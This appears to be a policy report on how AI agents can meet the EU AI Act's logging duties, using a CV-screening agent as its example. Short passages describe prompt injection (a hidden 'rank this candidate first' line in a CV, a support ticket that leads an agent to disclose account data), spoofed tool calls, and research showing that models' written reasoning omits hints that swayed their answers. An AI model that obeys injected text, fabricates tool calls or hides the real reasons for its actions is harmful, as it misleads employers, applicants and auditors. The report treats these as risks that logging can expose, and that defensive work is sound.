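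One successful run proves little, because an agent may take different steps each time. Even if it passes 20 independent runs in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, which is practical if a computer can run the test overnight. The tester should also vary the fault, for example by filling the disk or by letting the logging service accept entries and then discard them. The last fault is the hardest to notice because the agent receives no error message.

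A provider that follows Annex VI would run this test itself and put the signed report in the technical documentation. A notified body could demand the test or run it itself.

### When a new model or tool reopens the assessment

An assessment applies to the system as it was when the provider assessed it. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer continues to use the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

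A change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment. Under a special rule in Article 43 for systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. This rule does not cover replacing the language model, because the recital describes learning as automatic adaptation, but the provider can still plan for a replacement under the general definition. It could state which kinds of model it may switch to, which tests a new one has to pass, and what happens if it fails. An authority should not accept a plan that merely reserves the right to use "any future model", because it describes no particular change.

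CERRE, which had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft for the series, works through a case close to the running example. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance data and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. It then describes four smaller changes that are harder to classify:

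- the retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not only entry-level ones;
- it retrains the model on the past year's applications, which may shift results between demographic groups;
- it changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings;
- the vendor switches to a newer general-purpose model, and accuracy changes significantly.

According to CERRE, providers can choose a broad initial assessment, which costs more but leaves room for later changes, or a narrow one, which leaves whoever makes a later change to pay for reassessment. The broad assessment is probably cheaper in the long run for a screening agent whose model changes several times a year.

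A new tool or model can make the log incomplete or inaccurate. Suppose the provider adds a tool that looks up applicants' professional licences, and the tool connects to the register directly instead of through the program that writes the log. The scores may be as good as before, but the log will be missing the agent's licence checks. If those checks matter for Article 12, the change affects compliance and, unless the provider had planned for it, is a substantial modification. Similarly, if the old model called one tool at a time and the new one calls five at once, a logger built for the old model may mix up the results. Repeating the logging test after every change of model or tool would catch both faults, whether or not the law requires a new assessment.

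An employer that makes the substantial modification becomes the new provider and must carry out the Annex VI procedure itself. The original provider normally has to help, and since the July amendment this help expressly includes sufficient technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. That information should cover how the log can fail, because an employer can hardly discover this from outside.

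An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody has modified it. In CERRE's hospital example, one vendor makes a planned update that improves the accuracy of a system estimating patients' risk before surgery. Another vendor's alarm system, which uses those estimates to set its thresholds, may then perform worse. A screening agent depends in the same way on a search engine or on another company's agent. If neither provider has made a substantial modification, no new assessment follows, and the change would show up only in monitoring and logs.

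A general-purpose agent that starts outside the high-risk class has no initial assessment to compare later changes against. CERRE warns that such an agent, once it has tools and access to a company's systems, may contribute to high-risk tasks that nobody deployed it for. CERRE considers the rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to this case and calls for guidance.

### Complying without a cited standard

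A provider does not need a harmonised standard to pass the Annex VI procedure. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 notes that the essential requirements are written so that companies can assess conformity without one. It offers four approaches, which a provider can combine:

| Approach | Availability for logging in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal | None |
| Common specifications | None |
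| Other standards | Existing standards for particular sectors; ISO/IEC 24970 once published |
| Other technical specifications or solutions | The provider's own design, or one that an industry body recommends |

The draft's example of another standard is EN 62586-2, which covers instruments that measure the quality of electrical power. It specifies how much aggregated data to log, as opposed to raw measurements, for each type of event. An agent's provider cannot copy those rules but could write similar ones, such as a rule to store the full text of web pages that affected a score and only the addresses of the others.

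A provider that uses its own logging design has to show that the log meets Article 12. A sensible file would list the article's three purposes, name the events that serve each one, and include the test reports. The European and international draft standards can guide the provider, but following a draft gives no presumption of conformity.

Common specifications would give a presumption of conformity. Under Article 41, the Commission may adopt them if, among other possible grounds, the standards bodies have missed their deadline, as they have for logging. A second condition is that no reference to a suitable standard has appeared in the Official Journal and none is likely to appear within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the logging standard in May 2027, so the Commission could argue that this condition is not met. That argument will be hard to maintain if the date slips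 again.

Providers might not welcome common specifications, because these are less voluntary than harmonised standards. A provider can ignore a harmonised standard without giving a reason, as long as it complies with the law. If it departs from common specifications, Article 41 requires it to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

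## Which events and fields an agent should record

A provider has to turn Article 12 into a concrete list of events, whether it follows the draft standard or its own design. The draft's risk-based method is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, because the provider cannot list all of the agent's uses and hazards in advance. The draft's five groups of events don't solve this, because the provider still needs to know those uses and hazards to decide what belongs in each group.

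Assessing events one at a time can also hide the risk. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that many violations lie in a sequence of steps. An agent may be allowed to read a database and to send emails, but if it reads the database and then sends an email, it may have leaked confidential data. A provider that rated each kind of event separately might log neither step. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but its example shows that a log needs ordinary steps as well as alarming ones.

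### A fixed core, additions and profiles

The simplest way for a provider to choose events without knowing the task is to set a fixed core of events that every agent logs, whatever it is doing. An assessor can test the core with invented tasks, and it covers uses that nobody foresaw. But it misses anything specific to one use, such as a bias monitor for parental leave, which no general list would include.

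The agent could also log more when it is put to a sensitive use or calls a sensitive tool. Sensitive uses are hard to recognise in time. An employer might ask the agent to summarise some attached files and, an hour later, to rank the people described in them. If detailed logging starts with the ranking, the log will lack the web pages the agent used for the summaries. Sensitive tools are much easier to recognise, because the program that carries out a tool call receives the tool's name before running the call. A rule such as "keep a full copy of every outgoing email" therefore takes effect in time.

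Or the deployer could choose a profile, a named set of logging settings for a use such as hiring or accounting. The employer knows what it is using the agent for, and Article 26 already requires it to monitor a high-risk system. But an employer that expects complaints has a reason to pick the profile that records the least, and a recruiter who uses the agent without telling the IT department won't pick one.

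These methods work best together. The provider can build in core logging that customers cannot switch off, attach extra logging to risky tools, and offer profiles that only add to the core. A hiring profile might store each applicant's score and the criteria behind it in separate fields. Combining the methods would help a provider whose agent the Commission treats as high-risk because of its broad marketing. If the agent failed to recognise a hiring task, the log would still contain the core entries, although an authority might not consider those sufficient for recruitment.

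The amount of logging a mandatory core requires depends on what the agent does, though providers may object that it burdens harmless work. An agent that drafts a birthday message, for example, calls no tools and reads no outside content, so its log would have only a few entries.

### The core list

| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The instruction, who gave it and with what authority | Did someone entitled to do so ask for this? |
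| Versions of the model, system prompt, tools and policies | Which system acted, and under which rules? |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | What did the agent do? |
| Outside content that entered the model's input | What could have influenced the next step? |
| Approvals, refusals and interruptions | Who or what could have stopped the action, and did they? |
| Errors, including timeouts and retries | What failed, and how did the agent carry on? |
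| The final effect on the world | What changed as a result? |

The system prompt is the standing text that the provider or deployer places before the user's instruction. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers of agents record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The list above is similar, but it adds authority and approvals and leaves out the model's reasoning, which raises separate problems.

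### Instructions, authority and versions

As well as the account the agent used, the log should state what the permission behind each action covered and when it ended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes five layers: the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool. For each tool call, it examines "whose authority is exercised, for what task, through which delegation chain". In the screening example, a valid password for the mailbox shows that the agent was able to send an invitation, but not that the HR manager was allowed to have invitations sent, or that this permission still applied on the day.

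An agent that logs in as the HR manager makes this harder, since the mail server's records will make it look as though she wrote the emails. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, under which an agent acts explicitly "on behalf of" a user and proves its own identity and the user's permission separately. Sub-agents need identifiers too, even if they exist for only two minutes.

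Logged versions are used for the European draft's check that a system stayed within its approved version. Kainan and Hershman propose a log format with one field for the model an agent requested and another for the model that actually ran. The distinction matters because a general model name may point to a newer version from one day to the next. But their format makes both fields optional and requires only the name and version of the software around the model. For Article 12, the model's version should be mandatory too.

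A change to the system prompt can matter as much as a new model. If someone adds "prefer candidates with recent experience", people returning from parental leave may drop down the ranking. Tool descriptions belong in the record because the model uses them to choose between tools. The policy version lets an inspector judge an email by the rules that limited the agent's actions when it was sent.

### Tool calls and outside content

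The program that carries out a tool call should write the log entry without relying on the model's text for what happened, because a log assembled from that text could contain actions that never took place. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

The program should write one entry before the call runs and another when the result arrives, both with the same identifier. Kainan and Hershman's format works this way. If the server crashes halfway, the log contains a call with no result, so an investigator knows to check with the mail server. A program that writes only after success would leave no record of the call.

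Outside content includes search results, web pages, incoming emails and attachments. It needs its own item because an attacker can hide instructions in it, a technique called prompt injection. An applicant could add "rank this candidate first" to a CV in white text on a white page. Surapani and colleagues note that an inbox is both a tool the agent uses and a source of untrusted text. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that reads a support ticket with hidden instructions and then discloses account data. In a log that shows only which tools ran, the attack would look like normal work.

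The agent should record where each piece of content came from and include a pointer to a stored copy. A web address alone isn't enough, because the page may have changed by the time a rejected applicant complains.

### Approvals, refusals and effects

Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has to read a lot of text under time pressure may approve everything. The entry for an approval should therefore include the reviewer's name and decision, what the program showed the reviewer, when it did so, and when the reviewer clicked.

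A refusal can come from the model, a rule in the program or a person. A logger that records only completed actions will miss refusals, yet a hundred blocked attempts to open personnel files would be a good reason to stop the agent. For an interruption, the log needs both the time someone pressed the stop button and the time the agent stopped, because the agent may have sent emails in between.

Errors such as the failed page load in entry 4,117 belong in the core, together with what the agent did next.

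The final effect of a tool call can differ from the result it returns. For example, a mail server can accept a message and report an hour later that delivery failed. The log should therefore let the program add an entry about the effect later, and it should distinguish "no effect" from "effect unknown".

### A complete entry for one email

Suppose the agent has ranked all 400 applicants overnight, and the next morning the HR manager approves invitations for the best 12. The entry for the email to applicant no. 27 could look like this, with invented values:

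| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry | No. 12,031 in the trace for this post |
| Event | Tool call: send email |
| Time | Call 14 March 2028, 09:14:31; result 09:14:32 (Central European Time) |
| Instruction | "Rank the applicants and invite the best 12"; HR manager, user 0417 (entry 1) |
| Acting agent | Screening agent, instance 3, on behalf of user 0417 |
| Authority | Send interview invitations for this post from the jobs mailbox; valid 13 to 17 March; not withdrawn at the time of the call |
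| Model | Requested: "latest"; used: version of 2 March 2028 |
| Other versions | Agent software 4.2; system prompt 17; tool list 9; hiring policy 6 |
| Arguments | To: applicant no. 27; subject: "Interview invitation"; text: stored copy A; no attachments |
| Outside content | CV (entry 782, stored copy B) and web page (entry 787, stored copy C), by way of the ranking (entry 12,001) |
| Policy check | Allowed: recipient is on the applicant list |
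| Approval | User 0417 approved all 12 emails at 09:13:50, 40 seconds after they appeared; shown: names and email text, not scores (entry 12,018) |
| Interruption | None |
| Errors | None; first attempt |
| Result | Mail server accepted message no. 88213 |
| Final effect | Delivery not yet confirmed |

An inspector can see from this entry that the HR manager had the authority to invite people and that she approved the email without looking at the scores, so the employer could hardly present her approval as a check on the ranking. If the email bounced, a later entry with the same message number would record that.

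A real log would be machine-readable and would not repeat the versions in every entry. It could store them at the start of the run and add an entry whenever one changed. The line on outside content is the hardest to produce because a model usually cannot process 12,000 steps at once. The agent works from its own summaries, so the program has to track which pages each summary came from.

### What OpenTelemetry covers

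OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for monitoring data, so that software from different companies can read it. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover model runs and tool calls, while OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover the agent as a whole. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields, which the project has since moved to a separate repository. In the versions from before the move, the match with the core list is uneven:

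| Core item | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|
| Instruction and authority | Chat history, if switched on; no field for authority |
| Versions | Agent version and model, when available; system prompt and tool definitions, if switched on |
| Tool calls | Tool name and call number recommended; arguments and results only if switched on |
| Outside content | Part of the chat history and tool results, if switched on |
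| Approvals, refusals, interruptions | No field for approvals; a code for why the model stopped |
| Errors | Error type required when an operation fails |
| Final effect | No separate field |

Much of the pattern arises because the conventions serve engineers looking for slow or failing software, who seldom need to know whether an HR manager was entitled to send invitations. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. An agent with default settings would log that it ran a tool called "send email" at 09:14:31, but not the email's recipient or content.

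For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. The sample entry does the same with its stored copies. This keeps the log small and lets the employer give more people access to the log than to the CVs. The April 2026 text had not yet defined a common format for these references and listed it as a to-do.

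The conventions are still changing. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved them to a new repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August. The project labels them "Development". Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software for routing and monitoring AI traffic. According to Wang, the newer text also covers planning steps and connections to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking agents to outside programs.

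Products that claim to follow the conventions do not all produce the same data. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a May 2026 talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, compared more than a dozen of them. Some replaced the standard field names with their own. One sent every number as text, and another attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each call its own span. If the field names don't match, a dashboard can show zeros without reporting an error. Groves advises developers to look at the raw data. An assessor should do the same, because the label "OpenTelemetry-compatible" in a provider's documentation is weak evidence of what its agent logs.

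### OWASP, IETF and NIST

OWASP, a community project on software security, takes a similar approach to content. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, now at version 1.0, contains 191 testable requirements at three levels. The screening agent would need at least level 2, which is meant for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions. Chapter 12 covers logging. It was chapter 13 in a pre-release text, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*. The opening requirement in that text, probably now 12.1.1, applied to every AI system. It called for logging the time, user, session, model version, system prompt version and safety filter decisions, among other things, but not prompts or responses by default.

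That requirement covers versions better than many agent logs do, and the filter decisions record some refusals. It calls for a hash of the input, a short code computed from the text, instead of the text itself. Anyone who still has the text can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed. But if a web page has changed since the agent read it and nobody kept a copy, the hash can't recover the old version, so a hash is useful alongside a stored copy but a poor substitute for one.

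Several people have proposed record formats for agents at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires four kinds of field: the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a level of trust. It also refers to the AI Act's logging duty. An architecture draft submitted to the IETF in May comes closer to addressing the gaps in OpenTelemetry, because it treats auditing as linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) focuses on who signs the entries, and *Verifiable ACRs* (IETF, 2026) focuses on whether recorded conversations are faithful.

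None of these is a standard. Sharif submitted the draft as an individual, which the IETF allows anyone to do. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. A provider can borrow field names from any of these documents but cannot expect its customers' software to recognise those names.

The widely used AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, covers how organisations manage risk but prescribes no format for an agent's log. Bengio and colleagues draw on NIST's work for release decisions and for tests of whether attackers can hijack an agent, but they draw on the OECD, China and the EU for auditability.

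### When a log cannot support a legal finding

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a company can fulfil its duty to log and still lack the records needed to establish legally relevant facts. The argument covers only yes-or-no findings about specific events. To support such a finding, Janssen writes, a record needs typing, which connects an event to a legal category, for example by marking a file as protected data. It must also show how events relate, such as where a piece of information came from or whether a permission was valid when the agent used it.

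Janssen works through four findings, starting from a bare log that shows what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. Applied to the screening agent, they look like this:

| Finding | What a bare log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company? | The agent ran a web search | That the search terms included an applicant's name and went to an outside company |
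| Could a person have intervened? | The agent sent an email | Who could have stopped it, and how long they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | The agent read a personnel file and later wrote to a hiring manager | Whether the message drew on the file |
| Was the delegated authority valid? | The agent used the mailbox | Whether the permission was in force and covered this email |

In each row, two different situations could leave exactly the same log. A bare log would show the same email at 09:14:31 whether the HR manager's permission had ended the evening before or ran until Friday. No analysis of the log could tell the two cases apart, even if the company had carefully protected it from tampering or recorded more entries of the same kind.

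Put like this, the argument is almost self-evident, since nobody can read from a record what it doesn't contain. Janssen concedes that it would be trivial if the logs companies keep today already had both features. Many probably don't, because the conventions above lack fields for authority and approval. Janssen has also planned an experiment, which has no results yet. One panel of experts would get bare logs, another would get logs with links between events, and a third would get logs with both links and legal categories. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion is wrong or trivial for that setting.

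An agent should always log relations, but it needs legal labels mainly where the provider has chosen not to keep the content. If the employer keeps the search terms, a lawyer can decide years later whether they were protected data. Janssen's criterion seems to allow this, since it accepts information in a "functionally equivalent form". But nobody can work out afterwards whether a permission was in force at 09:14:31 unless some system recorded it at the time.

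Janssen doesn't claim that Article 12 requires any of this, and relies more on Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight. A company cannot show that effective oversight was possible if its records don't identify who could have stepped in. But Article 12 may also require some of this, since a log that cannot support the European draft's checks on version and intended purpose arguably fails that article.

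Janssen stresses that meeting the criterion guarantees neither honest records nor good oversight. The criterion also leaves out fairness and non-discrimination, the main concern in recruitment, because these are patterns across many decisions rather than facts about single events. To find out whether the agent disadvantages people over 55, an equality body would need the scores and ages of all 400 applicants.

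### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they produce an answer or a tool call. For an applicant's score of 61, this text, such as "14-month gap in employment, deduct five points", may be the only part of the log that looks like an explanation. Bengio and colleagues want developers to record this reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. They report that Google does so "where feasible". Kainan and Hershman's format has an event type for such reasoning.

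A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its output. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are long out of date, and questions with planted hints are not job applications, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a screening agent would behave in 2026. The results do show that a model can produce a plausible explanation that omits the deciding factor.

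This makes the reasoning more useful for raising suspicion than for dispelling it. An employer has a strong reason to investigate if parental leave is listed there as a weakness. But the leave may still have lowered the applicant's score when only skills and experience are listed, so reasoning of this kind is weaker evidence if the employer offers it as proof of fair treatment.

A better way for an investigator to find out what influenced a score is to run application no. 138 again with the parental leave removed and everything else unchanged, and compare the results. Because the output varies, this takes many runs of each version of the application. It also requires the original input, the model version, the system prompt and the settings that control randomness, for which OpenTelemetry has fields. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the investigator can no longer run this test, and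 the model's reasoning may be the best remaining lead.

Storing the reasoning has drawbacks too. The reasoning can contain speculation about an applicant's health or family that appears nowhere else in the log, which raises privacy problems. The company that licenses the model may share only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, so a standard could not require every provider to log the full text.

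The model's reasoning therefore fits better in a profile than in the core. A hiring profile could include it, while an agent that books meeting rooms could do without it. The log should label it as model-generated text and keep it separate from the fields the program fills in. An employer that has to explain a decision under Article 86 should not copy the model's reasoning without checking it.

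## How much detail to record, and how to link records across agents

Even with an agreed list of events, a provider has to decide how much of each event to store. The screening agent's log could record only that the agent opened a web page, or it could include a copy of the page. If several agents share the work, the log also has to show which entries belong to the same decision.

### Four levels of detail

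Each level includes everything in the level above it:

| Level | What the log holds | What an investigator can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task summary | Instruction, final ranking, versions, start and end | Who asked for the ranking, and that applicant no. 138 scored 61 | How the agent got there |
| Steps | Every model run and tool call in order, with its time and status | That the agent searched the web and one page failed to load | What it searched for and what it read |
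| Full content | Arguments, results, and the model's inputs and outputs | Which pages and summaries came before the score | Why the model turned them into a 61 |
| Rerun | Model settings, tool definitions, and a copy of the files and data the agent could reach | How the score varies when one detail changes | Whether a rerun follows the original path |

Two runs can show the same steps even though the agent read different things. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented financial cases. On average, 94–95% of the runs of a case ended in its most common decision. Agreement fell to 67–69% for the sequence of tool names, and to 45–52% when the comparison also included arguments and results.

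In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and reached the same decision. But in the first run it searched for earlier fixes with a term that found nothing, while in the other two a different term led to a summary of 50 earlier cases. A log of only the steps would show three identical runs. However, the 45–52% figure overstates the differences that matter, because an exact comparison also counts harmless changes of wording.

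*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research system that comes close to the fourth level. It saves the complete text assembled for the model before each call, every tool definition and tool call, and every change to files in the agent's workspace. The agent cannot see the extension that does the logging.

Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that many logs are detailed enough to replay a decision but not to judge it. An inspector may also need to know whether the right data was available and whether the conditions for human intervention were met.

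### Why a rerun may take a different path

The fourth level may be less safe than it sounds, because an inspector who reruns the agent may not see what happened the first time. Besides varying model output and changed data, *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) points to retries and different choices, which change how often a step runs. The page that failed to load in entry 4,117 would probably load in a rerun, and applicant no. 138 might then get a higher score.

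Some variation remains even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), hosted models vary because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together. The difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed, the number that starts its random choices, produced exactly the same output when replayed.

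*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) is more optimistic, calling model output "nearly deterministic". It cites one experiment in which more than 98% of tokens matched when the settings were fixed, and another with exact matches on a fixed type of chip. But if each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, a 200-token output would match completely only about 2% of the time. Real mismatches may cluster, and many will only change a phrase. Still, in the paper's own tests, code repeated exactly but the wording of prose changed, and a screening agent writes mostly prose.

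Chawla and Koul's software, Chronicle, stores the input and output each time the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route. During a replay, it returns the stored outputs, so the run proceeds as before without new model calls. Developers can also run one part live with new code. In one test case, an agent had mistaken a sum of money for a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock when asked to sell roughly $1,000. The replay confirmed that a new limit would have blocked the sale. All six test cases were short and used simulated models, so they are weak evidence of how Chronicle would perform on a run of 12,000 steps.

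In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), Khatchadourian notes that a fixed list of stored tool responses is not enough if the agent makes different tool calls during a rerun. If the screening agent searches for a different employer the second time, the log has no result to return, so the tester needs a rule for such cases.

A provider that can keep either the results or the settings, but not both, should keep the results. The stored page and model output show what happened to applicant no. 138, while the settings only make a new run possible. The settings are still useful for testing whether parental leave lowers scores, because that test compares many new runs.

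### How large the log becomes

Logging only metadata for the 12,000 steps of the screening run takes up 24 MB, assuming 2 kB per step. Logging full content as well takes up 720 MB in total, or 1.8 MB per applicant, assuming 60 kB per step.

Measurements from real agents suggest a much wider range. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected 357,161 steps from 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents. A typical step added about 1,800 tokens to the context, the text that the model receives, while the whole context averaged about 154,000 tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that makes 7 kB of new text or 615 kB of context:

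| What the log stores at each step | Size per step | 12,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (assumed) | 2 kB | 24 MB |
| New text only (from Zhu and colleagues' averages) | 7 kB | 86 MB |
| Full content (assumed) | 60 kB | 720 MB |
| The whole context every time (from Zhu and colleagues' averages) | 615 kB | 7.4 GB |

A screening agent could start a fresh context for each applicant, so its contexts would probably be shorter than a programmer's. Even so, the size of the log depends more on how often it stores the same content than on whether it includes content at all.

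If each step adds the same amount of text and the log saves the whole history every time, *n* steps take up *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units of storage, compared with *n* units if the log saves only the new text. The 30 steps for one applicant then take up 465 units instead of 30. A single history of 12,000 steps would take up about 72 million units instead of 12,000, although an agent would have to shorten its context long before that.

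*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui et al., 2026) measured this effect in eight software frameworks for building agents. In one test, an agent read a 2 kB status file 200 times, and LangGraph left 323 MB on disk because it saved the full history at each step. In a separate test with questions about ten documents, six of the eight frameworks kept enough to reconstruct the conversation at every step, using 0.33 to 5.10 MB per task. If screening one applicant took as much storage as one of these tasks, 400 applicants would need about 130 MB to 2 GB.

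Most of this data is repetition. When Yu and colleagues stored each block of text once and replaced the copies with references, the data shrank by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and they found nothing missing when they checked the restored data. *Hearsay* (2026) reports a similar problem with a separate audit ledger for coding agents. The ledger needed only 1.08 times the space of the agents' own records but took up 2.78 times as much, mainly because two of the three agents rewrote their whole record at every step and the ledger saved each version.

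Logging hardly slows an agent down. Chawla and Koul measured 23 microseconds for each recorded call, or about 0.3 seconds over 12,000 steps. Storage is also cheap, and even 7.4 GB fits on a memory stick. Speed and storage costs are therefore weak reasons for an employer to keep no content from a hiring round. Volume matters more to a provider with many customers. In the one commercial system that Yu and colleagues measured, the median task left 715 kB of data, but a tenth of the tasks left 81 MB or more. The better reason to store less is that the content contains a lot of personal data.

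### Sampling, and more detail after a warning

Operators of busy websites often keep only a sample of their traces, say one request in 100. That is enough to estimate how often pages fail or how long a search takes, but it is unlikely to help a rejected applicant, whose request has only a 1% chance of being in the sample.

Sampling single steps is worse. If a program has a 10% chance of keeping each step, it keeps both the reading of a confidential file and the email that leaked it in only 1% of cases. An agent's log should therefore include every step. Sampling is fine for the provider's general statistics, or for extra copies of bulky content that didn't affect a decision.

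A system can also store brief entries and switch to full content when a warning sign appears, such as a blocked tool call or an alert from a bias monitor. Solozobov describes three tiers that could support this. Lightweight records contain only the required fields, "sampled" records add a shortened account of the logic and context, and full records contain everything.

The objection is that detailed logging triggered by a warning may start too late to record the original error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In a 30-step run, the error would enter at about the fifth or sixth step and become visible about 20 steps later.

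An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs, although 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. For 88 of the runs, the researchers could compare its results with the step human annotators had marked as decisive, and in 37 of these the model placed the error's origin even earlier.

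A temporary buffer solves part of the problem. The program stores the full content of every step and deletes it after a set time unless a warning appears, in which case it keeps everything from the start of the run. This works for alerts that the software produces within hours, but not well for complaints, because a rejected applicant may not write to the employer until weeks later. The screening agent's log should therefore keep the material behind each score from the outset, even if nothing looks wrong.

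### When several agents share one decision

Suppose the provider splits the screening work among three agents. A coordinator receives the employer's instruction, a research agent checks each applicant's last job, and a scoring agent assigns the points. The score of 61 now depends on what the agents passed to each other. These exchanges are harder to follow in large tasks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a loan application that might involve hundreds of calls to other programs across several sub-agents.

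Solozobov identifies three problems with such systems:

- **Decision diffusion:** no single event is the decision, because it emerges from a chain of delegated tasks.
- **Evidence fragmentation:** each agent keeps its own records in its own format, with no shared identifier for the decision.
- **Responsibility ambiguity:** the coordinator has authority but sees little of the other agents' work, while they do the work without knowing the wider context.

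Solozobov counts how many of six types of evidence each of four kinds of system produces without extra logging. Rule-based software produces five, and multi-agent systems produce none. To fix this, Solozobov proposes that every agent record the task it received, the limits it had to respect, the tasks it passed on and its output, with identifiers linking each delegated task to the one it came from. A model can invent a justification afterwards, so evidence from ordinary software, such as the result of a permission check, must back up any reasons the agent gives.

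Solozobov assigned the ratings through theoretical analysis, without testing a working system. The claim that responsibility is impossible to trace without linked records is also too strong. An investigator could match most entries by time and content if the server were handling only one hiring round, but would be guessing if hundreds of tasks were running at once.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes the same problem in practice, with agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. A coordinating agent passed work to others that verified documents, retrieved credit bureau data and looked up the company's rules. To give rejected applicants the reasons that US law requires, the company had to know which document contributed each factor in the outcome. Records of individual model runs did not show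 this, so Guda and colleagues made the messages between agents the main unit of audit evidence.

The choice makes sense because messages carry one agent's results to another as input. In the screening example, the research agent might report "last job not confirmed" to the coordinator, which passes this on to the scoring agent. An investigator who starts from the score can follow those messages back to the research agent. But the messages don't show whether the employer denied the job or a page failed to load, so the investigator also needs the research agent's tool calls.

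The company logged tool calls, but at first the logs did not include the customer's case number, so an auditor who started with a rejected customer could not find that customer's calls. The company then required every tool call to carry the case number, which meant developers had to change the interface of every tool. Internal auditors could then reconstruct any case from its number alone. The evidence comes from one company and from people who worked on the system, but the problem is plausible, and including the case number from the start takes less work than adding it later.

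### Trace identifiers and parent links

Engineers had a method for linking records across programs long before AI agents. *Trace Context* (2019), a specification from W3C, the main standards body for the web, defines a short header that one program sends to the next with each request. In *Trace Context Level 3*, a newer draft, the header includes a trace identifier of 32 characters (16 bytes) for the whole task and a parent identifier of 16 characters for the operation that sent the request. Programs can generate the trace identifier at random because it is long enough that two tasks are extremely unlikely to get the same one.

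As Google Cloud explains in its documentation, every operation also gets an identifier of its own, and the first operation has no parent. With shortened identifiers, the work on applicant no. 138 could look like this:

| Trace | Operation | Parent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7c9e | a1 | None | Coordinator starts application no. 138 |
| 7c9e | b2 | a1 | Research agent checks the last job |
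| 7c9e | c3 | b2 | Web search |
| 7c9e | d4 | b2 | Second link fails to load |
| 7c9e | e5 | a1 | Scoring agent assigns 61 points |

The parent links show which operation started which, but not which information influenced the result. The failed page (d4) and the score (e5) are on different branches whose only common ancestor is the coordinator. To connect them, the score's entry also needs to reference the message "last job not confirmed", and that message's entry needs to reference the failed page.

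A trace may also end before the case does. If the HR manager approves the invitations the next morning, the software may treat the approval as a new request with a new trace identifier. The log should therefore also contain case numbers, such as one for the vacancy and one for the applicant.

### Where the links break between companies

Within one company, developers can make every program pass the identifiers on, but an outside search engine may ignore the header, and an outside model company may log the request under its own number. Solozobov concedes that the proposed links work only if every agent can produce such records, and an employer cannot force a commercial supplier to reveal how its agent handled a task.

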